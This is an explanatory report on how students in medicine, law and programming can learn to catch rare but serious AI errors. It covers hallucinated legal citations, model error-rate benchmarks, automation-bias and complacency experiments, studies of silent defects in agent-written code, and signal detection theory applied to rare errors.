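# Training students to catch rare but serious AI errors in specialised subjects

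## What a rare but serious AI error is, and how often such errors occur

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer most specialised questions in medicine, law, engineering and programming correctly. A rare but serious AI error is one that occurs rarely, perhaps once in a hundred answers or once in several thousand, and does real harm when somebody acts on it, such as when a patient receives the wrong dose or a court relies on a ruling that decided the opposite. Such errors usually read as smoothly as the correct text around them, so a reader has to know the subject or look something up to notice them. Students entering these professions need to learn to catch these errors, which is difficult to practise because almost everything they check will be right.

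### A court opinion with invented quotations

On 30 June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey published an opinion denying CorMedix's request to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the company of lying about one of its drugs. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. Neals (2025), the judge, later explained this in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, and said that his chambers and the law school both forbade such use.

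The company's lawyers found the mistakes and wrote to the court on 22 July. Their letter, detailed in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, identified three earlier cases whose outcomes the opinion had backwards. The opinion relied on one of them, a 2007 decision, as a case where executives had made misstatements by signing false certifications, but the court had dismissed that suit and declined to infer from the signatures that the executives knew anything. Five quotations did not appear in the decisions cited for them. Two more were statements that nobody had accused CorMedix or its chief executive of making.

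Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, lawyers suing another drug company had cited it in their own case, and they said they would withdraw the citation. Neals issued a new opinion on 19 August. Grassley (2025), the senator who demanded an explanation, pointed out that Neals had again refused to dismiss the suit, so the errors probably did not change that ruling.

According to Neals, the draft went onto the public docket before anyone had checked it. His chambers normally runs several levels of review and uses citation-checking software. Lawyers for the losing side, who had every reason to read the cited cases, found the errors.

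### The terms

Suppose a pharmacy student reviews 200 dosing answers from an AI tool, and four of them are wrong. All the examples in the table come from her work.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | The share of AI outputs, or of single claims within them, that are wrong | 4 wrong answers in 200, or 2% per answer |
| Catch rate | The share of the AI's errors that a person detects | She finds 3 of the 4, or 75% |
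| False alarm | Marking correct AI output as wrong | She rejects a correct dose because it looks high |
| Silent error | An error with no outward sign, which only someone who examines the content can find | A normal adult dose, in an answer about a small child |
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output beyond what its accuracy on the task warrants | She accepts answers about newborns, where the tool often fails, as readily as answers about adults |
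| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | The tool reports no drug interaction, so she never opens the interaction database |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its known fallibility calls for | She knows that one answer in 50 is wrong and still stops checking |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong machine advice | She dispenses the wrong dose |
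| Omission error | Failing to act because the machine gave no prompt | The tool shows no allergy warning, and she does not ask about allergies |

The CorMedix opinion contained both silent and more visible errors. It attributed one of the three misdescribed cases to a New York court in 2021, though the decision apparently came from a New Jersey court in 2025, so anyone who looked up the citation would have noticed a problem immediately. The opinion gave the correct court and year for the 2007 decision, so a reader could have found the mistake only by reading the decision itself.

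Automation bias, complacency and over-reliance are easily confused. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, and automation bias and complacency as possible explanations for it. A student can also over-rely on an AI without fully trusting it. If she is tired, she may accept an answer she half doubts because checking it would take more time or attention than she has.

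Ibrahim and colleagues also report the common definition of over-reliance, which is adopting an output that is wrong. This definition works poorly when errors are rare. If a tool errs once in a thousand answers, someone who accepts a thousand trivial answers without checking them has arguably made a sensible choice, even if one of them is wrong. A fairer test compares how readily people accept output with how accurate it is and how serious a mistake would be.

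Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and had three language models judge whether each involved people relying on a system without adequate checking. They counted a report only if all three models agreed that it did. The yearly number of such incidents has grown as AI use has spread, and their share of all reported incidents has not fallen over the past decade. These figures cannot give an error rate, because the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody records the uses in which nothing went wrong.

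### How often current models are wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the top five models got 2% to 4% of the prompts wrong. The prompts came in groups of four similar ones, and when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the whole group, the same five averaged 85.8%.

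Simple arithmetic may explain much of this apparently steep fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent of the last, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time and eight in a row about 78%. The single-try rate applies to a student who asks a chatbot one question, while a clinic that asks the same sort of question all day faces the lower rates for repeated tries. Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to teaching medicine or law. Kelly and colleagues picked prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which matters more for reading scans and engineering drawings than for reading contracts.

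Specialised facts are harder. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on law, health, software engineering, business and other fields in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Models may decline to answer. In December 2026 the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, got 79% right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. This implies that it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 9.

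The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. It describes how often a model guesses when it does not know. On the figures above, Fable 5.2's rate is about 57% (12 of 21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so whatever their accuracy, they answered at most about 4 questions in 100 wrongly. Somebody who can check the answers might reasonably prefer the model that knows more, while somebody who cannot is probably safer with the one that declines. However, a low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%, presumably by declining many questions.

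These questions are difficult, and the rates would be lower on the ordinary ones that students mostly deal with. The rates also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones on the original version of this test. When the firm launched the current version in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores dropped although no model had got worse.

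Even a model's developer can revise its estimate of the model's error rate within hours. When OpenAI launched its model Astra in 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found a hallucination rate of 4.2% at 3:11 in the afternoon and 2% at 5:20. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. The models themselves had presumably not changed in that time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance.

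Medicine and law have their own benchmarks, but the scores are not error rates. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, grades answers against criteria written by physicians, so a lost point may mean a false statement or an omission. The legal AI company Harvey has a benchmark of legal work, and Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 tasks from 24 practice areas. In that version, a memo that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination earns nothing, so a model could be right in nearly every sentence and still score badly.

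A teacher who wants to know how often a particular tool is wrong about children's doses or filing deadlines will therefore probably have to check its answers and count the errors. Even a teacher who checks 300 answers and finds no mistakes can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

### From a rate per claim to an error that gets through

If each claim in a document has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a document with 40 claims has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.995^40).

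| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 40 claims | 200 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 98% |

Each percentage in the body of the table is the chance that a document contains at least one error. A short answer and a long report from the same tool may therefore need to be treated quite differently.

Real errors are not independent. The lawyers' letter about the CorMedix opinion listed at least ten errors in one document, and one misread source could spoil several claims. If errors always arrived in groups of four, a rate of 0.5% per claim would affect only about 5% of 40-claim documents, with four errors in each. The total number of errors would be the same as if they were independent, but clustering helps the person checking, because finding one error is a good reason to recheck the rest of the document.

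What finally reaches a patient or a court depends on the checker as well:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of its answers and its user catches 60% of the errors, so 2% of answers contain undetected errors. A later version is wrong in only 1%, but the user has grown less careful because the tool is nearly always right, and now catches 30% of the errors. Undetected errors still fall to 0.7% of answers, about a third of the earlier rate. In this example, carelessness could not have cancelled the gain, because even a user who caught nothing would let through 1%, half the original 2%.

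The result is different for someone who started as an excellent checker. At a catch rate of 90%, the undetected error rate with the old tool was only 0.5%, and if the catch rate falls to 30% with the new tool, more errors go undetected than before. More generally, poorer checking can cancel out a fivefold drop in errors only if the checker used to catch more than 80% of them. Ordinary users probably catch fewer than that. A hospital pharmacy with two independent checks on each prescription may well catch more, so the places with the most careful review are most at risk if checking declines.

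The number of undetected errors also depends on how many answers people get from the tool. A thousand answers at an undetected error rate of 2% contain 20 such errors, and three thousand at 0.7% contain 21. If people use the better tool three times as much, the number of undetected errors stays about the same.

### What the count leaves out

An error rate per claim covers only the claims an AI makes, so it misses omissions. If an AI summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence in it can be true, but a reader who assumes the summary is complete risks making an omission error. The formula also leaves out false alarms, although each one takes up time and may lead someone to discard a correct answer.

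The formula's largest gap is severity, because it counts a misspelt street name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Suppose the tool that improved from 5% wrong to 1% made dangerous errors in 0.2% of answers in both versions, so that the whole improvement came from trivial errors. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 30% for both kinds of error, undetected errors in 10,000 answers would drop from 200 to 70, but undetected dangerous errors would rise from 8 to 14. An overall error rate cannot show whether real tools improve in this way. That requires grading errors by the harm they could do and counting the dangerous ones separately.

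Two court documents can each count as one faulty output even though much more is at stake in one than in the other. The CorMedix opinion concerned money, and the second ruling had the same outcome as the first. In New Mexico, the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and used the result to appeal a client's murder conviction. According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, his brief contained police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's supreme court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000. His client, who is serving a life sentence, now has a public defender, and the appeal was still pending.

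## How reliance grows while the AI keeps being right

The worked examples in the previous section assumed that people check less carefully as a tool becomes more accurate. Researchers have studied this decline among users of automated systems since at least the early 1990s. They usually explain it as a loop in which each correct output makes people a little less likely to check the next one.

Suppose the pharmacy student now uses a tool that gets one dosing answer in 100 wrong. She looks up the first answer in a reference book and it is right, as are the next 20. Each lookup takes her four minutes and changes nothing, so after a week she looks up only the doses that seem odd, and after a month hardly any. Then the tool gives a normal adult dose for a small child. She doesn't look it up, and unless somebody later traces the harm back to that answer, she will still think the tool has never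 been wrong.

Checking less also makes the tool seem more accurate than it is. If 1% of its answers are wrong, 1,000 answers will contain about ten errors. A student who catches 60% of the errors in the answers she checks will find about six if she checks them all, but only one or two if she checks a random quarter. Even if she counts only the answers she checked, she will estimate the error rate at 0.6% instead of 1%, because she counts the errors she missed as correct answers. If she checks 100 answers in a row, she still has a slightly better than even chance of finding no errors.

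Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this growing reliance as a positive feedback loop. Good advice raises trust, trust leads people to put less effort into checking, and because checking less usually does no harm, they check even less. They also describe a negative loop, in which a failure lowers trust and people start checking again. An accurate AI rarely triggers the negative loop, and an error that nobody notices cannot trigger it.

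### Experiments with automated systems

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied.

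Some of the constant systems were constantly poor, so a good track record cannot be the whole explanation. People seem to stop watching a system that never changes, whatever its quality. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently under every condition. A student who asks an AI for references while writing an essay against a deadline is more like the people who had other tasks to do while monitoring.

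Manzey and colleagues tested the two feedback loops directly. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and repaired them once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Before confirming a diagnosis, students could check it by clicking open the relevant tank levels and flow readings. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, according to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment.

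Half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis first. All of them then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that final wrong diagnosis, which is a commission error.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

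Students were much less likely to follow the wrong advice if they had seen the AI fail once early on (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44 who had seen no failure). The length of the correct run made no significant difference, and among students who had seen no failure, fewer followed the wrong advice after the longer run. This counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which students check a little less after every right answer.

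Students who saw no early AI failure opened 92.0% of the readings they needed for checking, and those who saw one opened 97.4%. Neither figure changed significantly over two hours. Trust rose over the first three half-hours among students who had seen no failure, and after an early failure it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had regained their trust still checked almost everything, so a rise in trust doesn't have to mean less checking, at least over two hours.

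Some of the decline may be in attention, which a count of clicks cannot measure. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a reading they needed, but five had opened all the readings they needed. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the earlier experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. The review also found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The 2012 results support the claim about instructions, since a fifth of the students who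 had seen no failure followed the wrong diagnosis despite the warning. The claim about training looks too strong, because Manzey and colleagues themselves suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. A later section on planted errors discusses this idea.

### Trust in chatbots may start high

The students in the spacecraft simulation could see from the instruments whether a diagnosis was right. People who consult a chatbot often have no similar way to check its answers, and they may trust it from the first conversation.

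Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked undergraduates 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. For the first four questions, the assigned answers were always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student. Of the students whose advisor had been right four times, 24 then heard it argue for a false answer, and 96% of those 24 adopted that answer.

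Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that students who received feedback followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Students without feedback followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned which model to trust. Reliance mostly began high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. It could still rise a little. In the first experiment, students who disagreed with the always-right model switched to its answer 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth.

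These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the students could not look anything up and felt unsure about the fifth question. Still, people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. If trust is high from the start, it does not require a long run of correct answers, and the lack of feedback matters more. A first-year student trying a tool for the first time may be no more careful than one who has used it for a year.

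### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would be a poor policy even for somebody with perfect attention. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching × loss > cost of checking

The error rate is the probability that an answer is wrong, the chance of catching is the probability that the check would expose an error, and the loss is the harm if a wrong answer gets through. Suppose a check takes four minutes of the student's time, worth $2, and exposes 60% of errors.

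| Answer | Error rate | Loss if an error gets through | Expected saving from a check | Worth $2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose for a hospital patient | 1% | $5,000 | $30 | Yes |
| Date in the student's own revision notes | 1% | $20 | $0.12 | No |
| Dose in coursework, older tool | 10% | $50 in lost marks | $3 | Yes |
| Dose in coursework, newer tool | 1% | $50 in lost marks | $0.30 | No |

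The student in the last two rows stops checking when the tool improves, which is the right choice for her own interests. The habit becomes a problem on a ward, where a wrong dose costs the patient $5,000 while she may lose only some embarrassment, say another $50 worth. If only her own loss counts, checking is worthwhile when the tool is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. If the patient's loss counts too, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.067%, or one answer in 1,500. When a tool's error rate is between those two figures, she will skip checks that somebody ought to make. The best models' error rates of 2% to 4% on easy questions, reported in the previous section, fall inside that range.

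A teacher can narrow the gap by taking marks off for AI errors that a student lets through. But if the tool is wrong once in 100 answers, a $2 check is worthwhile only if the student values the lost marks at more than $333, which is a large penalty for one line of coursework.

The student's chance of catching an error matters as much as the loss it would cause. If she knows so little about children's doses that she would recognise only 3% of the wrong ones, her check of the hospital dose saves $1.50 on average and is no longer worth making. That doesn't justify accepting the answer, because the expected harm from an unchecked dose is still $50. She should ask a pharmacist or work without the tool. Some users do give up a tool when checking takes too long. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of regular users of language models, describes one participant who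 stopped using them to find research papers because sifting out the fake ones would take at least as long as searching for real ones. Twenty-two participants had dropped the tools for some tasks and kept them for others.

The formula is rough. It leaves out false alarms, which make checking less attractive, and what a student learns about the subject by looking things up, which may be the better reason to check.

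Students who check less may be saving effort sensibly rather than becoming complacent. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave engineering students one of three aids for the same spacecraft task. Over time the students stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones. This saved effort and barely reduced their ability to spot a wrong diagnosis. But some complex faults required a longer check, in which the student had to operate the system and watch what happened. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip those steps. The other groups faced the same long check and did more of it, so the effort involved cannot by itself explain the difference.

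### Programmers who thought the code was fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied the same problem with a current tool, a coding agent that writes and edits programs by itself. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Most seemed to save effort deliberately, checking important work more closely and letting trivial work through. But one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," and another admitted that when very busy they might not even notice this happening, in which case they would not be deciding whether checking was worth the effort.

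In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For another two, its code failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining two, its code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions, so participants knew that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

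Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Time spent was a much better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

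In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks. They failed to recognise it in five of these, and recognised it but did not manage a repair in four more. They fixed the other 26, plus two that they found by reading and editing the code.

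Some tasks were much harder than others. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The stakes were also low, and one participant said they had put in less effort for that reason.

#### After a visible failure

Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects after the agent had visibly failed (40%) as before (39%), so there was no overall sign that failures restore checking. Dissanayake and colleagues then split the later defects by timing. Participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came directly after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between.

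The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive, so it doesn't establish that a single success cancels the lesson of a failure. The published counts also leave one resolved defect unaccounted for, since 12 and 1 make 13, while 40% of 35 tasks is 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, the difference is no longer statistically significant on a simple test of the counts.

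In the spacecraft experiment, however, students who had seen one failure were still checking nearly everything 20 correct diagnoses later. The kind of failure may partly explain why they differed from the programmers. A wrong diagnosis taught the engineering students that the aid could mislead them, whereas the programmers saw the supplied tests catch bad code, which might have made them trust the tests more. The evidence for a lasting effect is stronger, since it comes from groups of 22 students rather than six programmers, but neither experiment followed anyone for longer than a session.

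#### After seeing their results

Participants saw how well their first three solutions had done before starting the last three. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it, and the improvement remained when the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Participants made at least one extra check about as often in both rounds (about 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first and 91% in the second), but more of the later checks addressed what the task required, and participants interpreted the results better.

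This fits what Jones and colleagues found about feedback, but every participant saw the results, so practice may account for some of the gain. One participant also said that the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, which a student doing an ordinary assignment has no particular reason to do. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five, even though many participants had just learned that they had submitted faulty code.

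#### Who caught the defects

Participants rated their own Python proficiency. The six beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Each participant had only two such tasks, so the beginners resolved about two defects in total and the advanced programmers about eight, and the exact percentages mean little. The trend across the whole group was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.041).

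People who often handed multi-step tasks to an AI agent were no better at finding its mistakes than people who seldom did. The sample of 36 is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result doesn't support the hope that students will learn to catch errors just by using the tools a lot.

### How often students say they check

The Policy Institute at King's College London surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain in April 2026 for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that only 15% said they always verify AI output and 28% usually do. 19% said they rarely or never do. Yet 85% of the students who use AI had found problems in its output, most often factual errors.

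In *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026) got similar answers from American medical students in late 2024. Of the 157 who had used ChatGPT, 20% said they almost always cross-check its answers to medical school questions, 25% said they do so about three-quarters of the time, and just under half said they do so half the time or less. Students who said they understood AI at least moderately well were more likely to check often. However, the researchers estimated that only about 2% of the students they tried to reach had responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

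Students appear more careful in a survey by ProQuest (2026), which provides research databases to libraries. About 60% said they fact-check AI content most of the time or always.

None of these surveys followed the same students over time, so they cannot show whether checking declines with use. They also rely on each student's idea of what counts as checking. Nearly all the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could truthfully have said they checked the agent's work, but they missed most of the silent defects. A low rate of checking does not prove complacency either, because a student who checks a quarter of the AI's answers may be choosing the ones that matter.

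### Whether "always verify" teaches trust

Universities commonly tell students to verify everything AI produces. Michael Rowe, in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that this instruction defeats itself. In his view, its stated purpose is to build the skill of checking, but the people who give it also hope that students will catch the AI making mistakes and learn to distrust it. This second aim only works if students can catch the errors. Rowe argues that as models improve, the remaining errors are rare, fluently written and in areas where checking was always hardest. Students therefore check, find nothing and come to trust the tool more. Because checking takes effort and almost never turns up an error, they eventually stop doing it.

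Rowe gives no evidence for the unstated hope that verifying AI answers will make students more sceptical. A university could want students to verify simply so that fewer errors, such as wrong doses, get through, even if the students become no more sceptical.

Rowe's claim about catchable errors is stronger. If a tool is wrong once in 100 answers and a student catches 60% of errors, only about one check in 167 finds an error. The programmers' results confirm that errors can be very hard to find when the output looks right, although Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether better models make errors that are harder to spot. In 2026, however, most students in the King's College London survey had caught the AI in a mistake, yet fewer than half regularly checked its output. This casts doubt on the hope that catching errors will teach students to check, and on Rowe's explanation that students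 don't check because they rarely catch anything.

A student who checks an AI tool's answers and finds no errors should trust it somewhat more, because this is evidence that the tool is accurate, but she can easily trust it too much. If she catches 60% of errors, finding none in 100 checks is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%, which is much higher than she is likely to assume.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the habit dies. Rowe calls this "extinction", the psychological term for the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. But animals that were rewarded only occasionally usually persist longer after the rewards stop than animals that were rewarded every time, so an occasional catch might keep a student checking for some time. The engineering students kept opening nearly all the necessary readings through 20 correct diagnoses. However, they were paid, each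 check took only a few clicks, and the session lasted two hours, so their persistence may not carry over to a degree that lasts years or to slower checks such as looking up a court ruling. Their results do suggest that students can keep performing the check but stop taking in what it shows, a failure that Rowe's argument leaves out.

None of these experiments compared students who had to verify everything with students who did not, so Rowe's main claim, that the rule increases trust, is still untested. His practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. He wants students to learn which claims they can check independently, and to practise where the feedback rewards checking.

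Some of that feedback would take a teacher little time to give. If 30 students each check ten answers from the tool that is wrong once in 100, they will come across about three errors between them, and at least 27 students will probably find none. If the teacher shows the errors they find to the whole class, all 30 learn that the tool can be wrong and what its mistakes look like.

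## Why rare errors are missed even by people who are looking for them

A student who checks every answer will still miss some errors, and she will probably miss a larger share of them if errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Prevalence is how often the thing people are looking for occurs, so a tool that gets one answer in 100 wrong has an error prevalence of 1%. The effect appears even in people who look at every item and have no other task, so losing the motive to check, as described in the previous section, is not the only reason people miss errors.

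Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for something in a picture, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Nobody seems to have tested the effect directly on AI-written text or code, so applying it there involves some guesswork.

### Rare targets in pictures

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

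Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found a similar pattern with moving scenes. They showed 16 licensed drivers dashboard video clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when half of the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when hazards were rare, in 1.4% of safe clips instead of 8.6%.

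In another of their experiments, 32 drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%, although each driver saw only five hazards at the lower rate. Telling half the drivers about the prevalence effect and urging them to watch for rare hazards made no significant difference. With 16 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the warning clearly didn't solve the problem.

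In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied even rarer targets using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The data covered about 200 million trials, but the rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise.

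Players' success in finding an item depended on how often that particular item appeared. Some kinds of AI error are also much rarer than errors in general. If a tool is wrong in 2% of its answers but confuses adult and child doses in only 0.1%, a student who regularly catches its other mistakes may still be unprepared for that one.

Professionals miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested experts who look for breast cancer in X-rays. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that these experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common.

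### Hasty answers and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff objected that many of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. When the answer is nearly always "no", people get into the habit of pressing "no" quickly, and sometimes do so just before they realise they have seen the target. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

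| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so they recognised most of those mistakes themselves. After corrections, their miss rate still rose with rarity, from 4% to 10%. This rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, so the result is weak evidence that rarity had no further effect.

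Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated the test with road hazards. Drivers who could change each answer still missed 34.1% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 18.0% at 50%, so haste explains little of the effect in that task. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that haste mattered in radiology, where people typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and concluded that radiologists' misses had causes other than rarity. The later result with mammographers counts against this conclusion. A student reading a paragraph of AI output also has time to reconsider. Hasty responses seem more likely when a programmer accepts one short suggestion after another, and an option to undo the last click would help in that case.

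*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on 60 people searching at 10% and 50% prevalence. If mind wandering is the main cause, shorter checking sessions might help. But it cannot easily explain the drivers' results. If the drivers' minds had wandered on about a quarter of the clips and they had pressed "no hazard" each time, their detection rate would have fallen from 82% to 60%, as it did, but their false alarms would have fallen only from 8.6% to about 6.3%. False alarms actually fell to 1.4%, which suggests that drivers needed stronger evidence before they would report a hazard.

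### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell two things apart and how much evidence they need before they report one of them. Suppose every answer the pharmacy student reads causes her some unease. Wrong answers cause more on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine.

The theory treats this unease as a number. The numbers for right answers follow a bell curve, and those for wrong answers follow one of the same width but with a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she cannot tell wrong answers from right ones.

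The criterion is the amount of unease she needs before she calls an answer wrong. Researchers usually measure it from the midpoint between the two averages and write it as c. At c = 0 she is as likely to miss a wrong answer as to reject a right one. With a higher c, she raises fewer false alarms and misses more errors. Her two rates follow from the two numbers:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

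Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that she calls wrong.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Call the prevalence p. Before she reads an answer, the odds that it is wrong are p/(1 − p). Unease at exactly the level c multiplies those odds by e^(d′ × c). She should call the answer wrong once the odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which gives

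best c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and correct decisions cost nothing.

| d′ | Prevalence | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best c | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | Equal | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | Equal | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1% | 99 times as much | 0 | 84% | 16% |
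| 3 | 1% | Equal | 1.53 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1% | 99 times as much | 0 | 93% | 7% |

With d′ = 2, the catch rate under the best criterion therefore falls from 84% to about 10% when errors go from half of all answers to one in 100, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, a student using that criterion would catch about ten errors and reject about five right answers. If she set c at 0, she would catch 84 errors but also reject about 1,570 right answers. So someone who misses most of the rare errors may be careful and competent but using a criterion that minimises the total number of mistakes. That is the wrong aim when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

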